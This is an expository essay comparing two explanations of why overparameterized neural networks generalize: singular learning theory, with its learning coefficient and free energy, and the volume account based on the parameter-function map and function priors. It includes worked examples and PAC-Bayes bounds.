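# Singularities or Parameter-Space Volume: Two Explanations of Why Neural Networks Generalize

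## The generalization puzzle and learning as Bayesian updating

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the network gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. The trained network often gives the right outputs on new inputs too, which researchers call generalization. This is puzzling because a large network could fit the same examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give wrong outputs on other inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trace the question back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why such networks don't overfit. A network overfits when it matches accidental details of its examples and then predicts badly on new inputs.

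Two explanations of generalization start from the observation that many different parameter settings produce the same function. Singular learning theory, which builds on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work, concerns the geometry of the best-fitting settings. The volume account, which Ard Louis and co-workers at Oxford developed, concerns how much of parameter space each function takes up.

### Fitting the data and predicting well

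CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers, consists of 60,000 small colour pictures, each with one of ten labels (airplane, frog, truck and so on). A network for this task takes a picture and outputs a probability for each label. The loss on a picture measures how bad those probabilities are, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and the training loss is the average over the training pictures. Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeatedly adjusting all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it fastest. In practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates that direction from a few examples at a time. They also hold some pictures out of training, and the test error is the share of these that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is used to estimate performance over the whole distribution that the pictures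 come from. The average loss over that distribution is the population loss, which nobody can compute exactly.

A network with more parameters than training examples is overparameterized. Statisticians traditionally warn against this. Enrico Fermi credited John von Neumann with the quip that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant, and a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. Joar Skalse, who has worked on the volume account, gives a more modern comparison in the essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Fit a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points and you should expect terrible predictions. Train a network with 500,000 parameters on 50,000 images of handwritten digits and it predicts well, and adding parameters usually helps. (The contrast is a bit too clean. One commenter replied that many polynomial regressions also start improving again as one adds more terms.)

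Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the problem clear by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 with every training label replaced by a random one. They didn't retune anything, and the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 27 per picture, still reached 100 percent accuracy on its training set. On test pictures it scored 9.78 percent, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it again scored 100 percent in training, but 85.75 percent on the test. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fit 95.20 percent of a million random labels.

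Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels, and the networks still fit every training picture. If we treat the untouched pictures as the training set and the others, with their original labels restored, as the test set, this shows that some parameter settings fit the whole training set but do no better than chance on the test set. Ordinary training on the correctly labelled pictures alone could end at such a setting, but it doesn't.

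When SGD trains a network on random labels, training error and test error end up about as far apart as they can get. So SGD isn't limited to a set of functions small and simple enough for classical learning theory to guarantee that the two errors stay close. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) add in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this doesn't refute the classical theory. Its theorems give conditions under which good generalization is guaranteed, and a learner can generalize well without that guarantee.

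Deliberate safeguards against overfitting don't explain much of the success either. Inception scored 89.05 percent on the test with two common safeguards, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, and 85.75 percent without them. Mingard and colleagues treat gains of this size as a separate question, of interest mostly to practitioners. The dispute is over why the score is anywhere near 85 percent rather than 10.

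Mingard and colleagues study functions that take seven binary digits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 functions. A training set that gives the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs still leaves 2^64 functions that fit it, about 2 × 10^19. On any input outside the training set, exactly half of these functions return 1 and half return 0, so a learner that chose uniformly at random among them would have a 50% chance of being right.

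### From parameters to functions

Training clearly doesn't select evenly among functions. To explain how it does select, we need to distinguish a network's parameters from the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which sends each setting of the parameters to the function the network then computes. Training adjusts the parameters, but they affect predictions only through this function.

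Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes one number x and has two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight w and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network then adds the two results, with a further weight a on each:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

When w₁ = 1, a₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₂ = 1, one neuron responds to positive x, the other to negative x, and the network computes |x|.

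Swapping the two neurons along with their weights, so that w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, gives a different point in parameter space but the same sum, and therefore the same function. Starting from the original setting, doubling w₁ to 2 and halving a₁ to ½ also leaves the function unchanged, because the neuron's output doubles and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the change. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so a whole curve of settings computes |x|. Other designs have other symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For instance, with the S-shaped tanh function in place of ReLU, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the function unchanged.

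This redundancy gives a layer of d neurons d! equivalent orderings and one free scale per neuron. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, for ReLU networks, only reordering and rescaling leave the function unchanged at every parameter setting, among a broad class of smooth maps of the whole parameter space.

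Rescaling and reordering remove too few dimensions to resolve the puzzle. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained had a single layer of 512 hidden neurons and 1,209,866 parameters, and it fit 99.34 percent of the random labels. In a ReLU network of that size, rescaling accounts for only 512 of the 1.2 million dimensions. There are 512! ways to reorder the neurons, a number with more than a thousand digits, but reordering only makes copies and removes no dimensions.

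The more interesting redundancy is the kind that only some functions have. In the tiny network, |x| needs one neuron for each side of zero. Apart from the swap, that forces a₁w₁ = 1 and a₂w₂ = −1, two equations on four parameters, which leaves a two-dimensional surface of settings. ReLU(x), which is flat on the left and rises on the right, can be computed by any setting with both w₁ and w₂ positive and a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1. This single equation leaves a three-dimensional surface. So if you draw the four parameters at random, you are much more likely to land very close to ReLU(x) than equally close to |x|. This unevenness comes from the map from parameters to functions, without anyone designing it into the network, and both explanations of generalization rely on something roughly like it.

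### Prior, posterior and inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues use a standard textbook distinction between bias by restriction, where the learner cannot return certain functions, and bias by preference, where it can return them but tends not to. The random-label experiment suggests that large networks have little bias by restriction, so their bias must be mostly by preference, which Bayes' rule can express cleanly.

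Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing any data. The bell curve from which programmers draw a network's starting weights can serve as the prior. Through the parameter-function map, the prior also gives each function a probability, the chance that randomly drawn parameters compute it. Updating these probabilities on the training data gives the posterior. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, any function that gets a training label wrong is eliminated. If only two functions survive, with prior probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the three-to-one ratio set by the prior. In principle, one could sample from this posterior by drawing parameters from the prior until a draw fits the training data.

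Singular learning theorists work with a graded version, over parameters. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write it in the usual way: after n examples, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)),

where φ is the prior density and Lₙ the training loss. A setting with a slightly higher loss stays in the running for a while, and its weight relative to better settings shrinks exponentially as n grows.

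Nobody trains a large network by Bayesian updating, but researchers model training this way partly because the posterior is easier to analyze. It depends only on the architecture, the prior and the data, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Where gradient descent ends up is very hard to analyze because it depends on the starting point, the step size, the batch size and many other factors.

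The remaining assumption is that the optimizer isn't the main source of generalization. Valle Pérez and colleagues point to experiments in which replacing SGD with plain gradient descent changed generalization by at most a few percent. They then make what they call an informal assumption, that SGD samples the settings with zero training error close to uniformly. On the singular side, Wang and Murfet write that the match between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Similarly, the mathematician Lionel Levine, in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD. Experiments will have to settle whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling, but this isn't what divides the two camps. Skalse, who thinks singular learning theory fails to explain generalization, explicitly declines to object to it on these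 grounds.

### The two explanations

Singular learning theory begins with the parameter settings that have the lowest population loss. Because of redundancy in the parameters, these settings form curves and surfaces rather than isolated points. In some places, such as where surfaces cross, an unusually large share of the nearby settings is almost as good. The learning coefficient measures this and is lower where the share is larger. Watanabe proved that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the optimal settings with the lowest learning coefficient, and that the expected error of the Bayesian prediction falls roughly as the learning coefficient divided by the number of examples. Lowering the coefficient ordinarily requires fewer parameters, but in a network it can be far lower than the parameter count suggests, so a huge network can predict like a much smaller model.

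The volume account explains generalization mainly by the parameter-function map. Randomly drawn parameters produce functions with short descriptions many orders of magnitude more often than complicated ones. Among the functions that fit the data, training finds each roughly in proportion to the volume it occupies. The regularities in real data are mostly simple, or at least much simpler than random labels. So a network will tend to find a simple function that fits, and on the problems people care about, such a function will tend to be right.

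### What an explanation has to deliver

The puzzle is why neural networks with a million parameters generalize well from only tens of thousands of examples. With unlimited data, their success would need no special explanation, because enough examples rule out every function that predicts badly, under fairly mild conditions and whatever the learner's initial preferences.

In a reply to Skalse's essay, Daniel Murfet, one of the main developers of singular learning theory for neural networks, split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people actually give them. The second is much harder, because the answer has to involve something specific to neural networks and something specific to the data. The data matters because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners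 predict equally badly on average across every possible target function, so a learner's preference for some functions over others helps only when it suits the problem.

Sterkenburg and colleagues warn against stopping at the claim that networks prefer simple functions. The length of a function's description depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function, on any of the usual definitions, to good prediction. Calling a preference for certain functions "simplicity" can make an assumption about the world look like a principle of method.

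Both camps have theorems about prediction error. Watanabe's formula holds in the limit of large samples. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound that applies at finite sample sizes. Under this bound, the expected error is small if randomly drawn parameters are likely enough to fit the training labels. Neither result explains why the network's built-in preference suits data such as photographs of frogs and trucks.

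## The learning coefficient: how fast volume shrinks near an optimum

Singular learning theory starts with how much of parameter space is nearly optimal. The volume V(t) is the prior probability of drawing parameters whose population loss is within a small tolerance t of the lowest that any parameters reach. The learning coefficient describes how fast V(t) shrinks as t shrinks.

Sumio Watanabe worked out the answer in a series of papers from 1999 on and a 2009 book. For small t,

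V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. It is always a rational number. The integer m, the multiplicity, lies between 1 and the number of parameters. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and V(t) is just a power of t.

### Three losses worked by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter w between −1 and 1, and its population loss is w². The settings within t of the minimum run from −√t to √t, so V(t) = 2√t, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. (This is a length. A uniform prior on the interval would halve it to make it a probability, which changes c and nothing else.)

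If the loss is w⁴ instead, the good settings run from −t^(1/4) to t^(1/4), so V(t) = 2t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. This loss has zero second derivative at its minimum, which is one way a model can be singular.

We can count the shrinkage in bits, where halving the set of acceptable settings is one bit. When the tolerance tightens a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the acceptable interval for the loss w² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, a factor of 10, or about 3.3 bits. For w⁴ it shrinks from 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of 3.16, or about 1.7 bits. Each further hundredfold tightening takes the same number of bits. Halving the tolerance takes exactly λ bits, and Wang and Murfet define λ this way, as the number of bits needed, in the limit of small t, to specify a parameter twice as close to the truth, as measured by the loss.

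Now take two parameters, each between −1 and 1, with loss w₁²w₂². The loss is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. A setting is within t when |w₁w₂| ≤ √t, and these settings form a four-armed star around the axes. For a given w₁ larger in size than √t, the other parameter can range over a length of 2√t/|w₁|. Adding this up over all values of w₁ gives

V(t) = 2√t · (log(1/t) + 2).

As t goes to zero, the logarithm becomes much larger than the 2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Reducing t from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires about 2.6 more bits, and each further hundredfold reduction requires slightly more than the last, approaching 3.3. For the ordinary bowl w₁² + w₂², the acceptable set is a disc of area πt, so λ = 1 and each hundredfold reduction requires 6.6 more bits.

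Losses of real models are more complicated than these, but a 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, near the optimum, a change of variables turns any real-analytic loss (one that equals its own power series) into a product of powers like w₁²w₂². Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* how to compute λ from this product. If a new variable u enters the loss as u^(2k), and the change of variables stretches volume by |u|^h, its ratio is (h+1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of variables that share it. For the bowl, we can substitute w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂. The loss becomes u₁²(1 + u₂²) and the area stretches by |u₁|, so the ratio is (1+1)/2 = 1, as expected.

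### Models with many parameters

In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single optimum. With d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying the parameters to within that tolerance takes another half a bit per parameter.

Singular models have smaller learning coefficients than regular models with the same number of parameters. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, Murfet gave the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. The loss doesn't change along the other two directions, so λ is 8/2 = 4 rather than 5. Halving the number of squares works for this simplest kind of redundancy, but it is not the definition of λ and fails for a loss such as w⁴.

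It also covers the two-neuron network from the previous section. To compute |x|, the network's four parameters had to satisfy two equations, so near those settings the squared-error loss behaves like a sum of two squares and λ = 1. ReLU(x) required only one equation, so λ = 1/2. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2 for any target function, but the network's λ depends on the target, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

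Watanabe's 2012 paper includes a larger case where λ is known. The models are linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and a hidden layer of adjustable width, and the data come from a network that needs only three hidden units. At width three the model has 36 parameters and λ = 13.5. At width six it has 72 parameters and λ = 17, whereas a regular model with 72 parameters would have λ = 36. Doubling the parameter count therefore adds 3.5 to the coefficient. Watanabe also estimated λ by sampling, without using the theoretical values. Over 100 data sets of 500 examples each, the estimates averaged 13.44 at width three and 16.53 at width six. Watanabe attributed the shortfall to smaller terms that the leading formula leaves out.

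λ can also be defined at a single setting, such as the one a trained network reaches. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts V(t) to a small ball around a setting w* that has the lowest loss in the ball. The restricted volume follows the same law, with a local learning coefficient λ(w*) and a local multiplicity. The coefficient of a larger region is the smallest local coefficient among its lowest-loss settings. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the local coefficient is 1/4 everywhere on the line w₂ = 0 and 1/2 everywhere on the line w₁ = 0 except the origin, so a region containing parts of both lines has λ = 1/4.

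The local coefficient need not be lower where lines of optimal settings cross, although people often associate low coefficients with these crossings. With the loss w₁²w₂², the local coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on both axes, including the crossing. Only the multiplicity changes there, from 1 to 2.

### The free energy of a region

Integrating the posterior weight from the previous section, φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), over a region of parameter space gives a total Z. The region's free energy is F = −log Z, so a region with lower free energy gets more of the posterior.

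V(t) makes Z easy to approximate. The training loss is a noisy version of the population loss, but under Watanabe's conditions the noise shifts F only by an amount that stays bounded as n grows. So we can sort the settings by how far their population loss exceeds the region's minimum, which some setting w₀ attains:

Z ≈ exp(−n·Lₙ(w₀)) · ∫ exp(−nt) dV(t).

The factor exp(−nt) is close to 1 when t is well below 1/n and close to zero when t is well above it. In effect, n examples set a tolerance of about 1/n, and the integral is roughly V(1/n), or c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Doing the integral properly multiplies this by Γ(λ+1), a number that doesn't depend on n. Taking minus the logarithm gives

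F ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant,

where the "constant" consists of −log c, −log Γ(λ+1) and the bounded noise. We can check this on the loss w² with the noise left out. The integral of exp(−nw²) is very nearly √(π/n), and minus its logarithm is (1/2) log n − (1/2) log π, just as the formula predicts.

For a regular model, λ log n equals (d/2) log n, which is the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion. Statisticians have used this criterion to compare models since 1978, and Watanabe's formula extends it to singular models.

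The overall size of the region affects only c. If we stretch the valley w² sideways by a factor s, the loss becomes (w/s)² and V(t) = 2s√t. The exponent is still 1/2, but c rises from 2 to 2s and the free energy drops by log s. Making the valley a thousand times wider therefore lowers the free energy by about 6.9, regardless of the number of examples n, whereas λ log n keeps growing with n. So between two regions with equal loss, the one with the lower λ eventually gets more of the posterior, although n may have to be very large if the constants differ enough.

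The theorem requires a bounded parameter space, an analytic loss, and a prior that does not vanish around the optimum. It also requires that the advantage of the best setting over a nearby one not vary too much from example to example. This last condition holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Watanabe notes that it fails in general when a singular model can't do so, and Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The formula applies for large n, but the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite samples.

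### What each new example costs

Murfet explains λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve the tolerance. With n examples, the tolerance is about 1/n, so one more example tightens it to about 1/(n+1). This raises λ log n by λ log(1 + 1/n), which is very nearly λ/n. Doubling the data halves the tolerance and so adds λ bits in total.

In the discussion under Skalse's essay, Murfet describes the local learning coefficient λ as "the entropy cost per sample of incrementally refining an almost true parameter", where entropy is the logarithm of the volume that the learner has to give up. Murfet contrasts λ with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something on a fixed universal computer. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify something from scratch, while λ measures only what it takes to improve a parameter that is already close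 to a good setting. Whether parameters with a low λ also compute simple functions is a separate question.

The learning coefficient λ also affects the loss of Bayesian prediction, which averages the outputs of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. For the whole parameter space, F is minus the logarithm of the probability that this procedure gives to all n training examples. Adding another example raises F by minus the logarithm of the probability that the procedure, having learned from the first n, gives to the new one, which is the loss on that example. By the formula for F, this increase averages L(w₀), the lowest population loss, plus about λ/n. So the expected loss of Bayesian prediction exceeds the lowest population loss by about λ/n.

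This subtraction isn't a proof, because a remainder that stays bounded could still change by more than λ/n from one example to the next. Watanabe's theorem establishes that when the model can represent the true distribution, the expected excess loss, which is the Bayesian generalization error, is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The subtraction does show why the size of the region doesn't affect the result. Log c is in the free energy both before and after the new example, so it cancels.

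For Watanabe's linear networks with 500 examples, the formula gives an expected error of 13.5/500 = 0.027 at width three and 17/500 = 0.034 at width six. A regular model with as many parameters as the wider network would have an expected error of 36/500 = 0.072. The extra parameters raise the expected error, but by much less than their number would suggest.

A trained network is a single setting rather than an average over the posterior. If you draw one setting from the posterior and predict with it, the expected excess is (λ + ν)/n, where ν is a second coefficient that Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation. A low λ alone doesn't guarantee a small excess, because ν may be large. Murfet regards this single-setting formula as the closer match to what practitioners measure as test error.

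### Why a low coefficient is not a wide valley

Popular accounts say that a low learning coefficient means a big flat valley in the loss landscape, and researchers encourage this reading. The tutorial *learning coefficient estimation the details* begins by saying that the coefficient "measures basin broadness", where a basin is the low-loss region around a minimum, although it then gives the correct definition. Wang and Murfet describe a lower local coefficient as a "flatter" basin. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) says that the theory makes precise a statistical preference for "broader or less complex effective basins".

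The picture is accurate for w² and w⁴, since the graph of w⁴ is flatter near the bottom and its acceptable interval is ten times as long at a tolerance of 0.0001. But this comparison is fair only because both valleys have the same constant, c = 2.

A flat valley ordinarily means one with low curvature. Take the loss k·w², where k sets the curvature. The acceptable interval has length 2√(t/k), so cutting k by a factor of 10,000 makes the valley 100 times wider at every tolerance t. The learning coefficient λ stays at 1/2 because k affects only the constant c. Every minimum of a regular model, however wide, has λ = d/2. Lau and colleagues note that the constant can distinguish between these minima, while d/2 cannot.

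A narrow valley can also have the lower coefficient. Squeezing the quartic valley by a factor of 1,000 changes its loss to (1000w)⁴ and its volume to V(t) = 0.002·t^(1/4), but its coefficient is still 1/4, compared with 1/2 for w². At a tolerance of t = 0.0001, the w² valley is 100 times as wide, and it stays wider until t falls to 10⁻¹², where the two widths are equal.

The squeezed valley takes 10 more bits to find than the w² valley because it starts out a thousand times narrower. Each hundredfold tightening of the loss tolerance then adds 1.7 bits for the squeezed valley and 3.3 bits for w², so it takes six tightenings to make up the 10 bits. The learning coefficient measures how fast the number of bits grows as the tolerance tightens, and doesn't include the initial 10-bit difference.

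Lau and colleagues prove more generally that λ and m stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables in parameter space. The plain volume V(t), measured in the new coordinates, generally changes at every tolerance. Stretching a valley to a thousand times its width is such a change of variables, so λ can't be a measure of width. Lau and colleagues rightly count this invariance as a strength. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can make a minimum look much sharper without changing the function, which changes curvature-based measures but not the learning coefficient.

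## The function prior: how much parameter space each function occupies

The volume account focuses on how wide a valley is to begin with, which the learning coefficient leaves out. Its central quantity is the function prior P(f), the probability that parameters drawn at random from their prior distribution compute f.

For this to work, we have to count functions coarsely. The two-neuron network from the first section computes |x| exactly only on a two-dimensional surface in its four-dimensional parameter space. That surface has no volume, so P(|x|) is zero. Singular learning theory measures the volume of parameters that compute a function to within some tolerance, and studies how that volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Valle Pérez and colleagues keep the coarseness fixed by treating a function as a list of labels, one for each input in a finite set. Two parameter settings that give the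 same labels then count as computing the same function, even if the network's numerical outputs differ.

We can work out P(f) by hand for the two-neuron network if we consider only the inputs −1 and 1. Let the label be 1 when the output is positive and 0 otherwise, and draw all four parameters from bell curves centred on zero. Half the time, w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs, so each neuron responds to a different input and all four possible functions are equally likely. Otherwise, both neurons respond to the same input. That input is equally likely to get either label, while the other input gives an output of zero and so gets the label 0. Combining the two cases, "always 0" has a probability of 3/8, the two functions that tell the inputs apart have 1/4 each, and "always 1" has 1/8. "Always 0" therefore takes up three times as much of parameter space as "always 1", even though the prior over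 parameters treats positive and negative values alike.

### Why a complex function cannot have much mass

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that in larger networks these differences are enormous, and that P(f) falls roughly exponentially as f becomes more complex. Their formula is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so K̃(f) is a computable substitute, such as the compressed size of f's list of labels. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f or, to a first approximation, on the number of parameters. So once a network is large enough to express all the functions, adding parameters should change P(f) very little.

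A bound of this kind holds because a function with a lot of mass is easy to name. Suppose a short program describes the network and the prior, works out P(f) for every function, and lists the functions from most to least probable. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 functions can have a mass of 1/1,000 or more. A function with that mass is therefore among the first 1,000 on the list, and its position, a number of about ten bits, is enough to pick it out. In general the position takes about −log₂ P(f) bits, so

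K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c,

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and c is the length of the program that makes the list, plus a little overhead. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). If f has no short description, it can't have much mass.

A reply to Skalse in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* reaches the same bound by specifying a region of parameter space. Each bit halves the space until only the settings that compute f remain. The commenter wasn't sure how to count the bits when those settings lie in many scattered pieces. The list avoids this problem because a function's position in it depends only on the function's total mass.

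Most functions are complex. There are fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so among the 2^128 functions of seven binary digits, at most one in about 270 million has a description that short. How tightly the bound limits the other functions depends on c. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the information needed to describe a network grows only logarithmically with n, the number of binary inputs. A typical function takes 2^n bits, so we can neglect c when n is large. But at n = 7 a typical function takes only 128 bits, and a program that builds a network and ranks its functions may well be longer than that, so the theorem alone guarantees little for networks this small.

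Besides a simple map, the argument requires many functions and many more parameter settings than functions. The map must also be nonlinear and must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs. The digits of π, for example, have a short description, but a compression algorithm finds no pattern in them and would wrongly rate them as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the condition on pseudorandom outputs perhaps the least understood.

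### What the bound leaves open

The coding argument gives an upper bound on P(f) but no lower bound. "Always 1" is as easy to describe as "always 0", yet it has a third as much mass in the two-neuron example. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the functions that random draws produce typically lie close to the upper bound. Many simple functions could still lie far below it, because random draws almost never produce those. Skalse's essay goes further and treats 2^(−K(f)) as a rough estimate of P(f).

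The reply to Skalse raises what I think of as the main difficulty, namely that nothing in the derivation is about neural networks.

The derivation needs only a map from parameters to functions that is simple to describe, and polynomial fitting uses one too. Every such map gives little mass to extremely complex functions, yet polynomial fits can predict very badly, so this property can't be what distinguishes networks. An explanation must show why networks give non-negligible mass to more of the useful simple functions than other maps do. Networks still give little mass to some of these functions. The commenter's example is functions that a short program computes with a loop, which a network without loops can't easily express.

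The bound doesn't imply that P(f) is uneven, since it would still hold if each of the 2^128 functions had a mass of 2^−128. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that if a map is biased, the bias will follow their formula. Mingard and colleagues prove that P(f) becomes uniform in the fully chaotic limit, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. People don't normally train networks with such settings, but these networks are about as easy to describe as ordinary ones, so the simplicity of the map can't fully explain the bias.

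A random network can also be likely to compute a complex function even if each complex function is rare. *A Brief Note on Simplicity Bias* illustrates this with binary strings. Few strings consist almost entirely of zeros, while exponentially many are an even mix of zeros and ones, so a random string may well be mixed even if each mixed string is very improbable. Similarly, roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each had a mass proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity would get the same total mass, and about half of the seven-digit functions drawn at random would have a complexity above 64 bits.

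This matters less once there are training data. Suppose the target function has a complexity of 20 bits and parameter space is divided evenly among 128 levels of complexity. The target then occupies about 2^−27 of parameter space. A function unrelated to the target matches 64 training labels with probability 2^−64, so even if unrelated functions fill nearly all of parameter space, those that fit the labels occupy only about 2^−64 of it. The target occupies over 100 billion times as much. Functions that differ from the target on only a few unseen inputs also fit the labels, but they are nearly right. So a learner can do well even if most random networks are complex, provided that the target occupies enough of parameter space. That requires a lower bound on P(f), which the coding argument doesn't provide.

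Kolmogorov complexity is less important to the account than it may seem. In the discussion under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a defender of the account agreed that Kolmogorov complexity isn't the best measure here and wrote that it appears only because of the coding bound.

### From mass to a guarantee

Let P(U) be the total mass of all the functions that fit the m training labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem of John Langford and Matthias Seeger to turn P(U) into a limit on the error. It applies to yes-or-no labels and to a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their mass. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the learner's expected error ε satisfies

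−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

This is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Suppose the functions that fit 1,000 examples have a total mass of 2^−100. Then ln(1/P(U)) is 69.3. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is ln(40,000), or 10.6. Dividing the sum of the two terms by 999 gives 0.080, so the error is at most 1 − e^(−0.080), or 7.7 percent. The calculation doesn't use the number of parameters.

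A rougher argument shows why this works. A function that is wrong on at least 8 percent of inputs gets 1,000 random examples all right with probability at most 0.92^1000, or about 6 × 10^−37. On average, then, the functions with at least that much error that fit all the examples have a total mass no greater than this. All the functions that fit have a total mass of 2^−100, over a million times more, so nearly all of that mass must belong to functions with a lower error.

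Apart from the small confidence term, the bound on the error is 1 − 2^(−k), where k is the average number of bits by which each example reduces P(U). If every function had the same mass, each label would halve P(U), so k would be 1. P(U) would then be 2^−1000 and the bound would be 50.6 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) or CIFAR-10. They reduced each task to two labels by grouping the ten classes into two sets of five. Estimating P(U) by counting random draws was infeasible, so they approximated it by treating the networks as infinitely wide.

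| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound ranks the datasets correctly by error, and it rises with the true error as more of the training labels are randomized. On the first two datasets, it guarantees that the networks do much better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees almost nothing, although the networks do learn something.

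The bound also depends on the variance of the weights under the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after training and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed. With the smaller variance, the bound was above 50 percent even for correct labels. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling would, which would weaken the assumption that lets them apply the bound to trained networks.

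P(U) can also be used to check whether the preference for simple functions that Sterkenburg and colleagues question is a good one for a particular dataset. A high value means that the prior suits the training labels.

### Where a large mass can come from

To explain a high P(U), we need a reason why useful functions have a lot of mass. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one such reason with random computer programs. Suppose the parameters are a string of 1,000 random bits, which a computer reads only as far as the first "END" marker. A program that takes 20 bits, including the marker, runs the same way whatever the other 980 bits are, so its function has a mass of at least 2^−20. Longer programs leave fewer bits free and get less mass. If we instead draw uniformly from the list of valid programs, with no unused bits, each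 program is equally likely regardless of its length.

*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) uses a lower bound of this kind for logical formulas built as random trees of AND and OR gates, whose leaves are input variables or their negations. Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický had proved that a large random tree on n binary inputs computes a given function f with probability at least ¼ · (1/(8n))^L, where L is the smallest number of gates that can compute f. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, so each additional gate that f needs lowers the bound by a factor of 6,272, or about 12.6 bits.

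Berchenko then considers guess and check, which means drawing trees at random until one fits all the training examples. This takes at most about 4 · (8n)^L draws on average, because by then the procedure is likely to have drawn the target function itself. A function that is right on no more than 90 percent of inputs fits all s examples with probability at most 0.9^s. If 0.9^s multiplied by the number of draws is small, the procedure is unlikely to return such a function. With a million pictures, this condition holds for targets of up to about 12,000 gates. Berchenko gives a rougher figure of about 350,000, which leaves out the constants. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the random trees, so trees far larger than the target needs don't overfit.

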